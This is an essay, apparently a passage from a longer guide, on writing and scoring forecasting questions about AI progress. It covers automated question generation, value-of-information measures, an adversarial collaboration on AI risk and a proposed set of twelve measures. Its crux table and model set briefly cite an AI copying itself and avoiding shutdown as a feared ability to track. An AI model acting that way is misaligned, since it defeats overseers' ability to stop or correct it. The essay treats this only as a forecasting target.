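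I would write detailed rules for the outcomes that seem likely and leave the rest to named judges. AI questions usually need more detail about the test than about the future of the company that runs it, because there have already been disputes over harnesses, the number of attempts and cheating.

### Yes/no, numeric or date?

The software question could take any of the three standard formats:

| Format | Possible wording | Main advantage | Main drawback |
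|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Will the 80% time horizon reach 40 hours by the end of 2028? | Easy to understand and act on | A tiny difference can reverse the answer |
| Numeric | What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2028? | Distinguishes a near miss from a large one | The source must be able to measure every likely value |
| Date | When will the 80% time horizon first reach 40 hours? | Needs no arbitrary deadline | May stay open for decades |

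Suppose a forecaster expects a median of 60 hours and gives a 25% chance to less than 30. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of at least 40 hours is 65%. On the yes/no question of whether the result will reach 40 hours, a result of 41 would give a Brier score of 0.12, and a result of 38 would give 0.43. On a numeric question with a logarithmic scale, the log score would differ by only about 0.03. The numeric format is fairer here, because a difference of three hours is very little evidence about the quality of the forecast.

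However, METR can't yet measure most of the values in that distribution. A numeric question would need an open upper end at the limit of METR's test. If most of the probability lies beyond that limit, the numeric format loses most of its advantage.

Date questions suit milestones that forecasters expect eventually but can't date to within a few years. They also show how the probability rises over time, which a single yes/no question doesn't. But if the milestone comes late or never, forecasters wait a long time for a full score, and the median date will drift later in the meantime.

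I made the example a yes/no question because planners could tie a decision to the answer and the fallback panel can easily answer yes or no. On Metaculus, an organiser could also put several yes/no questions with different thresholds on one page. Forecasts for 10, 40 and 160 hours would show much of what a numeric forecast shows, and 10 hours is within the range METR can measure.

### Can language models write and resolve questions?

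Some organisers avoid most of the drafting by using templates. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a program writes the dataset questions by inserting places, quantities and dates into fixed sentences, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. It checks the answers against the source's latest data every night. The initial bank had 4,375 questions of this kind. A language model removed low-quality questions, including ones from sites such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Templates rarely cause arguments about wording, but they cover only what a database already tracks.

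Bosse and colleagues, who work for FutureSearch, tried to automate more varied questions. Their system started with news articles and company forecasts and worked in five steps:

1. An AI agent searched the web and suggested up to seven rough questions for each text.
2. Another agent added precise resolution criteria.
3. Separate agents rated each question's quality, its clarity and whether an AI could resolve it.
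4. The system kept only questions with the highest rating on all three.
5. It removed duplicates.

Only 1,499 of the 14,073 candidates remained, about one in nine. Without web search at the first step, models wrote plausible questions about events that had already been postponed, and they invented sources for the answers.

To resolve the questions, the researchers used three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If these disagreed, which happened on 131 questions, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer. An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions chosen at random:

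| | Found among the 100 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulling | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Wrong resolutions | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimated rates are higher than the raw percentages because the researchers began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, so n cases in 100 give an estimate of (n + 1)/102. Two of the four wrong resolutions reversed yes and no. In the other two, the system answered questions it should have annulled, and it annulled only one of the three that needed it.

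Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system writes resolvable questions more reliably than Metaculus, which annuls about 8% of its questions. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for their system's annulment rate includes 8%. Their questions also all closed within about three months, whereas many Metaculus questions stay open for years and have more time to go wrong. In a separate check, outside forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

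A small rate of random errors has little effect on a large comparison of forecasters. If 2% of answers are reversed, a well-calibrated forecaster with a true Brier score of 0.134 will appear to score about 0.143, and one with 0.149 about 0.157, so the better forecaster still leads by almost as much. But some of the system's mistakes were not random. It had trouble with obscure events that hadn't happened, because the lack of a report doesn't prove that something didn't occur. The Gemini agents also tended to trust search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

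None of the 12 topics in the study was AI, so the error rates may not apply to questions about AI milestones. AI questions could well be harder, because the agents struggled with long PDFs and with pages that load data only after a click, and AI developers often publish benchmark results in these forms. An agent would also have to notice when two scores came from different harnesses, which some journalists missed when they reported Astra's results.

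The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. For a set of 1,500 questions, that is over 300 hours, so automation saves a lot of work. For a single important question about AI, 13 minutes is little time compared with what people spend forecasting it. I would use a language model to look for outcomes that a draft wouldn't clearly resolve and to collect evidence when the question closes, but have a person make the final decision.

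## How to build a set of AI questions, with an example

A clear question about METR's time horizon would show how well AI handles long software tasks, but not whether companies are using it, whether it is causing harm or how governments will respond. Anyone who wants to know whether AI will transform society needs a set of questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues write in *Conditional Trees* (2024) that forecasting researchers have concentrated on finding accurate forecasters and have done comparatively little work on choosing what they should forecast.

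### Clusters of small questions

Scenario planners imagine several futures and prepare for each, but there are often too many to prepare for. Forecasters can say which futures are likely, but they become less accurate the further ahead they look. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to combine the two methods by writing clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is coming.

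An invented example shows how a cluster works. A planner gives a 30% chance to a "fast" future, in which AI does most AI research by 2035, and 70% to a "slow" one. The planner then picks three smaller questions and estimates how likely a yes would be in each future:

| Small question | Chance of yes if fast | Chance of yes if slow |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI complete 40-hour software tasks by the end of 2027? | 80% | 30% |
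| Will AI companies' revenue double in 2027? | 70% | 40% |
| Will AI do half the research at a leading laboratory by 2029? | 60% | 20% |

The odds of the fast future start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A yes to the first question multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, and a yes to the second multiplies them by 0.7/0.4. After both, the odds are 2 and the probability is 67%. A yes to the third question then raises the probability to 86%, while a no lowers it to 50%.

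Multiplying like this is valid only if the answers are independent within each future. If a single new model both extends the time horizon and brings in customers, the calculation gives the second yes too much weight.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking several imperfect indicators instead of searching for a perfect one. They advise planners to decide in advance which results, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, would change their plans. Language models drafted most of their report, under the direction of human researchers.

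### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. The large question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000. Each interview lasted about an hour and produced a conditional tree, a chain of events that would make extinction more or less likely. The interviewees

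1. gave their current probability of extinction;
2. listed events that could happen by an early date, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot;
3. chose the best one and said what their new probability would be if it happened;
4. did the same for two later dates.

If someone started with a very high probability, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it.

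The researchers turned the results into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a similar record, then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

### Measuring how informative a question is

The researchers' measure is called the value of information. Let u be a person's current probability for the large question, c the chance that the smaller question resolves yes, a their new probability after a yes, and b their new probability after a no. The size of a change from u to a is

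D(a, u) = a ln(a/u) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − u))

and the value of information is the average change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

V = c × D(a, u) + (1 − c) × D(b, u)

V is also the amount by which the person expects the answer to improve their log score on the large question. The most anyone could learn is the answer to the large question itself, which is worth

M = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)

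so the researchers report V as a percentage of M. Without this step, people who are already nearly certain would seem to learn almost nothing from any question.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives figures for a person worried about AI who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. That person's estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

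1. The change after a yes is 0.062 ln(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 ln(0.938/0.75) = 0.123.
2. The change after a no is 0.297 ln(0.297/0.25) + 0.703 ln(0.703/0.75) = 0.0057.
3. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.029.
4. The maximum for someone at 25% is 0.562, so the question provides about 5% of what there is to learn.

The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current one, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, so a person who expects the answer to a question to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

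Questions about dramatic events are often less informative than they seem, because the events are unlikely. Suppose the same person thinks there is a 1% chance of an event that would raise their estimate from 25% to 90%. That question provides only 1.7% of the maximum possible information, about a third as much as the first one. It may still be worth tracking as a warning sign, but the event probably won't happen, and the estimate will then barely change.

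### Did the interviews produce better questions?

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025).

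| Question | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems take away basic rights or services from many people in a country | 3.6% |
| Best platform question: OpenAI succeeds in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| Second-best platform question: AI passes a demanding Turing test | 0.27% |

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. The question about rights and services has concrete criteria. For example, it resolves yes if AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

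The comparison probably makes the interviews look better than they are. The researchers had filtered their own questions but chose the platform questions by popularity, and people often forecast on a question because the event interests them in itself. The eight raters were relatively sceptical about AI risk and made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The most informative question would also be a poor early warning, because it resolves yes only after many people have died.

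The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for some of it. Anyone can now forecast on their best questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which includes the extinction question, four indicators, and a conditional pair for each indicator. In each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if the indicator resolves yes and if it resolves no.

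### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts). The other 11, the "concerned" participants, were domain experts recommended by people in effective altruism and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

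They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world's population or economy at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their estimates hardly converged:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
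|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was partly due to events outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

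The participants also looked for crux questions, near-term questions whose answers would most change their views. The table gives the median forecasts for some of the candidate questions, all of which resolve by 2030. "Risk" is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
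|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Government requires testing before AI models are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

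Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent. The participants estimated the risk after a yes, and the researchers calculated the risk after a no.

The METR question was one of the best for reducing the disagreement. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Several more years without such behaviour would somewhat reassure concerned participants.

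Small effects are to be expected, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. The groups also agreed on much of what near-term questions measure. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

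The groups' estimates of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and questions that resolve by 2030 can't provide much evidence about later centuries. The researchers didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once, which could have a larger effect than any single crux.

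Some of the most informative cruxes were about whether other people would change their minds. These questions can be informative because people who change their minds have presumably seen new evidence. But such a question doesn't specify what that evidence would be, so a government could use it only to track opinion.

### Choosing the measures

A crux question helps people learn about a larger question, but other questions are better for testing who forecasts well. The answer to the question about government testing would not change either side's view of the risk, but the concerned group put the probability of a yes at 80% and the sceptics put it at 10%. A yes is eight times as likely under the concerned group's forecast, and a no is 4.5 times as likely under the sceptics', so either answer would be evidence about which side forecasts the near future better.

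A set should include some outcomes that would surprise people who always expect rapid AI progress and some that would surprise people who expect slow progress. Besides questions on whether AI will pass some high score, it needs questions that the first group could get wrong, such as whether progress on a broad index will stall or whether companies will hire more junior staff.

Each measure needs several thresholds, far enough apart that at least one remains uncertain even if progress is much faster than expected. FrontierMath scores have almost reached the maximum, so organisers who relied on that benchmark would have few uncertain questions left to ask. When scores approach the maximum, organisers can ask about cost instead, for example how much it costs an AI to reach 90%.

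Asking about the same measure in three months, one year and three years produces some scores quickly, gives longer-range forecasts that are more useful for planning, and shows how quickly accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI brings major changes in the late 2020s, which is another reason to add new questions every quarter.

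The measures should also have different causes, so that one better model doesn't raise them all. The number of data centres depends on electricity and construction, for example, and public opinion depends partly on the news. LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, is a good model because it included several measures of this kind, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

| Measure | Value shown or cited | Median expert forecast |
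|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with no more than a year's experience | 7% | About 7% in 2030, 7.8% in 2040 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million in 2030 |
| Capacity of very large data centres worldwide | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts in 2030 |
| First year in which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | None given | 2032 |

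Junior hiring had been 15% in both 2019 and 2023. Some panelists blamed AI for the fall and others blamed the economy, so a forecast of 7% doesn't show that a person expects AI to replace junior staff. Company value per employee is similarly ambiguous, because an investment bubble would also raise it. An organiser who wants to know about automation should ask for the cause separately or include a measure that depends less on the economy.

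### Questions too distant to score

An organiser can use reciprocal scoring for questions such as extinction by 2100, as the persuasion tournament did. One way is to split skilled forecasters into two groups, keep them apart, and pay the members of each for predicting the other group's median. If the other group is trying to be accurate and knows roughly what you know, your best guess of its median is your own estimate of the truth. Forecasters then have a reason to think hard about the question even though nobody can check the answer.

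Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so it discourages people from using knowledge that others lack, and it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose Ann has good reasons to put a risk at 10%, but she knows the other group will say 1%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the other group's answer, her penalty is 0.0081 if she answers 10% and zero if she answers 1%. If both groups say 1% when the true risk is 10%, everyone gets a perfect score.

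Organisers can reduce the first problem by asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of the other group's estimate, then scoring only the prediction. The person's own estimate then earns no reward, but nobody gains by changing it. Organisers can also ask people to predict what a named panel will say in three years. That question resolves sooner and rewards people who can anticipate new evidence, although it still measures opinion.

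### How many questions are enough?

A comparison of two groups needs more questions than most tournaments have. For each question, the organiser subtracts one group's Brier score from the other's and then averages these differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, the average over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n. To have an 80% chance of finding a true gap of g, using the usual 5% test of significance, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives

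n = (2.80 × s/g)²

If s is 0.10 and g is 0.02, n is 14², or 196. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best language model on ForecastBench by a gap of about 0.02.

196 questions are enough only if they are independent. If they come in clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between the differences within each cluster, the variance of the average is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large. The number needed then rises to 490, or about 123 clusters.

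These inputs are assumptions, and nobody seems to have published the standard deviation for AI questions. ForecastBench allows a rough check. Dominus's 95% interval for the difference between the superforecasters and the market ran from −0.0354 to −0.0016 on 57 questions. That implies a standard error of about 0.0086 and a standard deviation of 0.065, which would reduce the 196 questions to 83. But those superforecasters could see the market price, so their forecasts were probably closer to it than the forecasts of two separate groups would be to each other.

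You can also check the assumed values against each other. If one forecaster always gives the true probability p and another misses it by d, the expected gap between their scores is d², with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)) per question. A gap of 0.02 means missing by 14 percentage points. The standard deviation is then 0.10 if p is 15% or 85%, as assumed, but 0.14 if p is 50%. If p were 50% on every question, the set would need 392 independent questions instead of 196.

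A pilot of about 50 questions would give better figures than any of these. It would also show how strongly the differences are correlated, which matters at least as much as the standard deviation.

Comparing more groups raises the number again. Four groups make six pairs, and with a 5% test for each pair, at least one false positive becomes much more likely. Dividing the 5% by six corrects for this but raises the 196 to about 303 and the 490 to about 757. Choosing one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory avoids this increase.

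### A model set

The 12 measures below are for planners who want to know whether AI will progress quickly or slowly. Forecasting would open on 1 January 2027, and each row would need full resolution criteria for every threshold.

| Measure | Source | Latest value | Thresholds | Dates | What it would tell us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon | METR | 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) | 10, 40 and 400 hours | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether AI can do long projects alone |
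| Best score on the Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 167 (September 2026) | 170, 185 and 215 | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether general progress is stalling or keeping pace |
| A 90% score on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC Prize | 62.7% for $26,000 (September 2026) | At any cost, under $10,000, under $1,000 | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether AI can learn unfamiliar tasks, and how cheaply |
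| Acceptance of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Proof-checking software, journals, Clay Mathematics Institute | No formal validation by 24 October 2026 | Computer check, journal publication, Clay acceptance | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether a famous claim holds up |
| AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown | METR or a similar evaluator | Forecasts in 2023: 25% concerned, 1% sceptics | One such finding | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether feared abilities appear in real systems |
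| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Epoch AI | $100 billion (July 2026) | $200 billion, $400 billion, $1 trillion | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | How much customers will pay |
| Share of junior staff among new hires at 15 technology companies | LEAP's source | 7% (late 2025) | Below 5%, above 10%, above 15% | End of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether companies still want beginners |
| Capacity of very large data centres | International Energy Agency | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 60, 80 and 110 gigawatts | End of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether power and construction limit growth |
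| Driverless taxis' share of US ride-hailing trips | LEAP's source | About 0.27% (end of 2024) | 2%, 7% and 20% | End of 2027, end of 2029 | How fast AI spreads in the physical world |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | Gallup | About 0.6% (late 2025) | 1%, 3% and 10% | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether AI becomes a major political issue |
| First public release of an AI system restricted on safety grounds | Official documents from the US, UK and EU | None that counted by June 2026 | One, two or all three governments | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether governments will slow AI down |
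| Worst single accident or attack caused by AI | Three named judges | No agreed count | 10 deaths or $1 billion, 50 deaths or $100 billion, 1,000 deaths or $1 trillion | March 2027, end of 2027, end of 2029 | Whether serious harm is arriving |

Several of the latest values are old, particularly those for data centres and taxis. The organiser should update them before opening the questions, because out-of-date figures misled respondents in the AI Digest survey.

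Thresholds for the time horizon can be chosen to fall between two possible growth trends. If the horizon doubles every seven months from METR's result in May 2026, it will reach about 9 hours by the end of March 2027, 22 hours by the end of 2027 and 240 hours by the end of 2029. If it doubles every 4.2 months, it will reach 18, 81 and about 4,300 hours by those dates. Thresholds of 10, 40 and 400 hours for the three dates, respectively, would therefore fall between the two trends, though the organiser would need a fallback for lengths that METR can't measure.

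The table contains 93 yes/no questions, of which 25 resolve in March 2027. If a measure's three thresholds have a correlation of 0.5, those 25 provide about as much information as 13 independent questions. If the exercise were repeated every quarter, it would take almost four years to reach 196 independent questions, and longer if errors persist from one quarter to the next. This set is big enough to follow AI's progress but too small to rank forecasters quickly.

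To rank the forecasters within a year, the organiser would need to write four new short-range questions every quarter on each of about 31 measures. That makes 496 questions, just over the 490 required. Many of the extra questions could come from templates, filled in with the names of individual companies, countries and benchmarks. Each batch needs new thresholds, because a question that everybody answers with 1% is almost useless for telling who forecasts better.

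### Who should forecast, and how to score them

The main comparison would involve four groups:

- superforecasters with good records on recent questions;
- AI experts whom the organiser has also selected by their scores on earlier questions;
- AI forecasters, including specialised systems and ordinary language models;
- a trend extrapolation whose formula the organiser publishes in advance.

Alexander estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, so including both would show whether the extra software is still worth paying for. AI forecasters did poorly on conditional questions around 2025, which is a reason to score them separately.

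The trend line has to produce probabilities as well as a median. For the time horizon, the faster trend gives a median of 18 hours in March 2027. Suppose past extrapolations over a similar period typically missed by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of two as one standard deviation, then 10 hours is ln(18.4/10)/ln 2, or 0.88, standard deviations below the median, and the chance of reaching it is 81%. The organiser must estimate the typical error from earlier data and fix it before the questions open, so that the trend line doesn't benefit from hindsight.

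The scoring would work as follows:

1. All four groups forecast on the same day and update on the same day each month. The trend line receives the same new data as the people and AI systems.
2. The organiser takes the median of each group. The three groups of forecasters should contribute equal numbers of forecasts to their medians, because averaging more forecasts removes more noise.
3. The Brier scores are averaged within each measure first and then across measures. Otherwise a measure with nine questions would count nine times as much as a measure with one.
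4. Scoring waits until a question's deadline, even if the answer is clearly yes sooner, so that the first results don't favour people who expect fast progress.
5. The confidence interval comes from redrawing whole measures at random many times, keeping each measure's questions together so that correlated answers don't make the result look more certain than it is.
6. The results appear separately for capability, adoption, harm and policy, and for each horizon. The organiser also publishes how often the outcome was above each group's median and which questions it annulled.

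The main test could compare the accuracy of superforecasters with that of the trend line, since nobody yet knows whether their judgement improves on a trend for AI questions. For measures such as revenue, the organiser should also collect full probability distributions and score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on a logarithmic scale.

Forecasters would also give their current probability of the fast future, and what that probability would be if each measure resolved yes or no. The organiser could then calculate the value of information for each row and replace the least informative ones. Any reciprocal scores for distant questions belong in a separate table, because combining them with Brier scores would mix accuracy with skill at predicting opinions.
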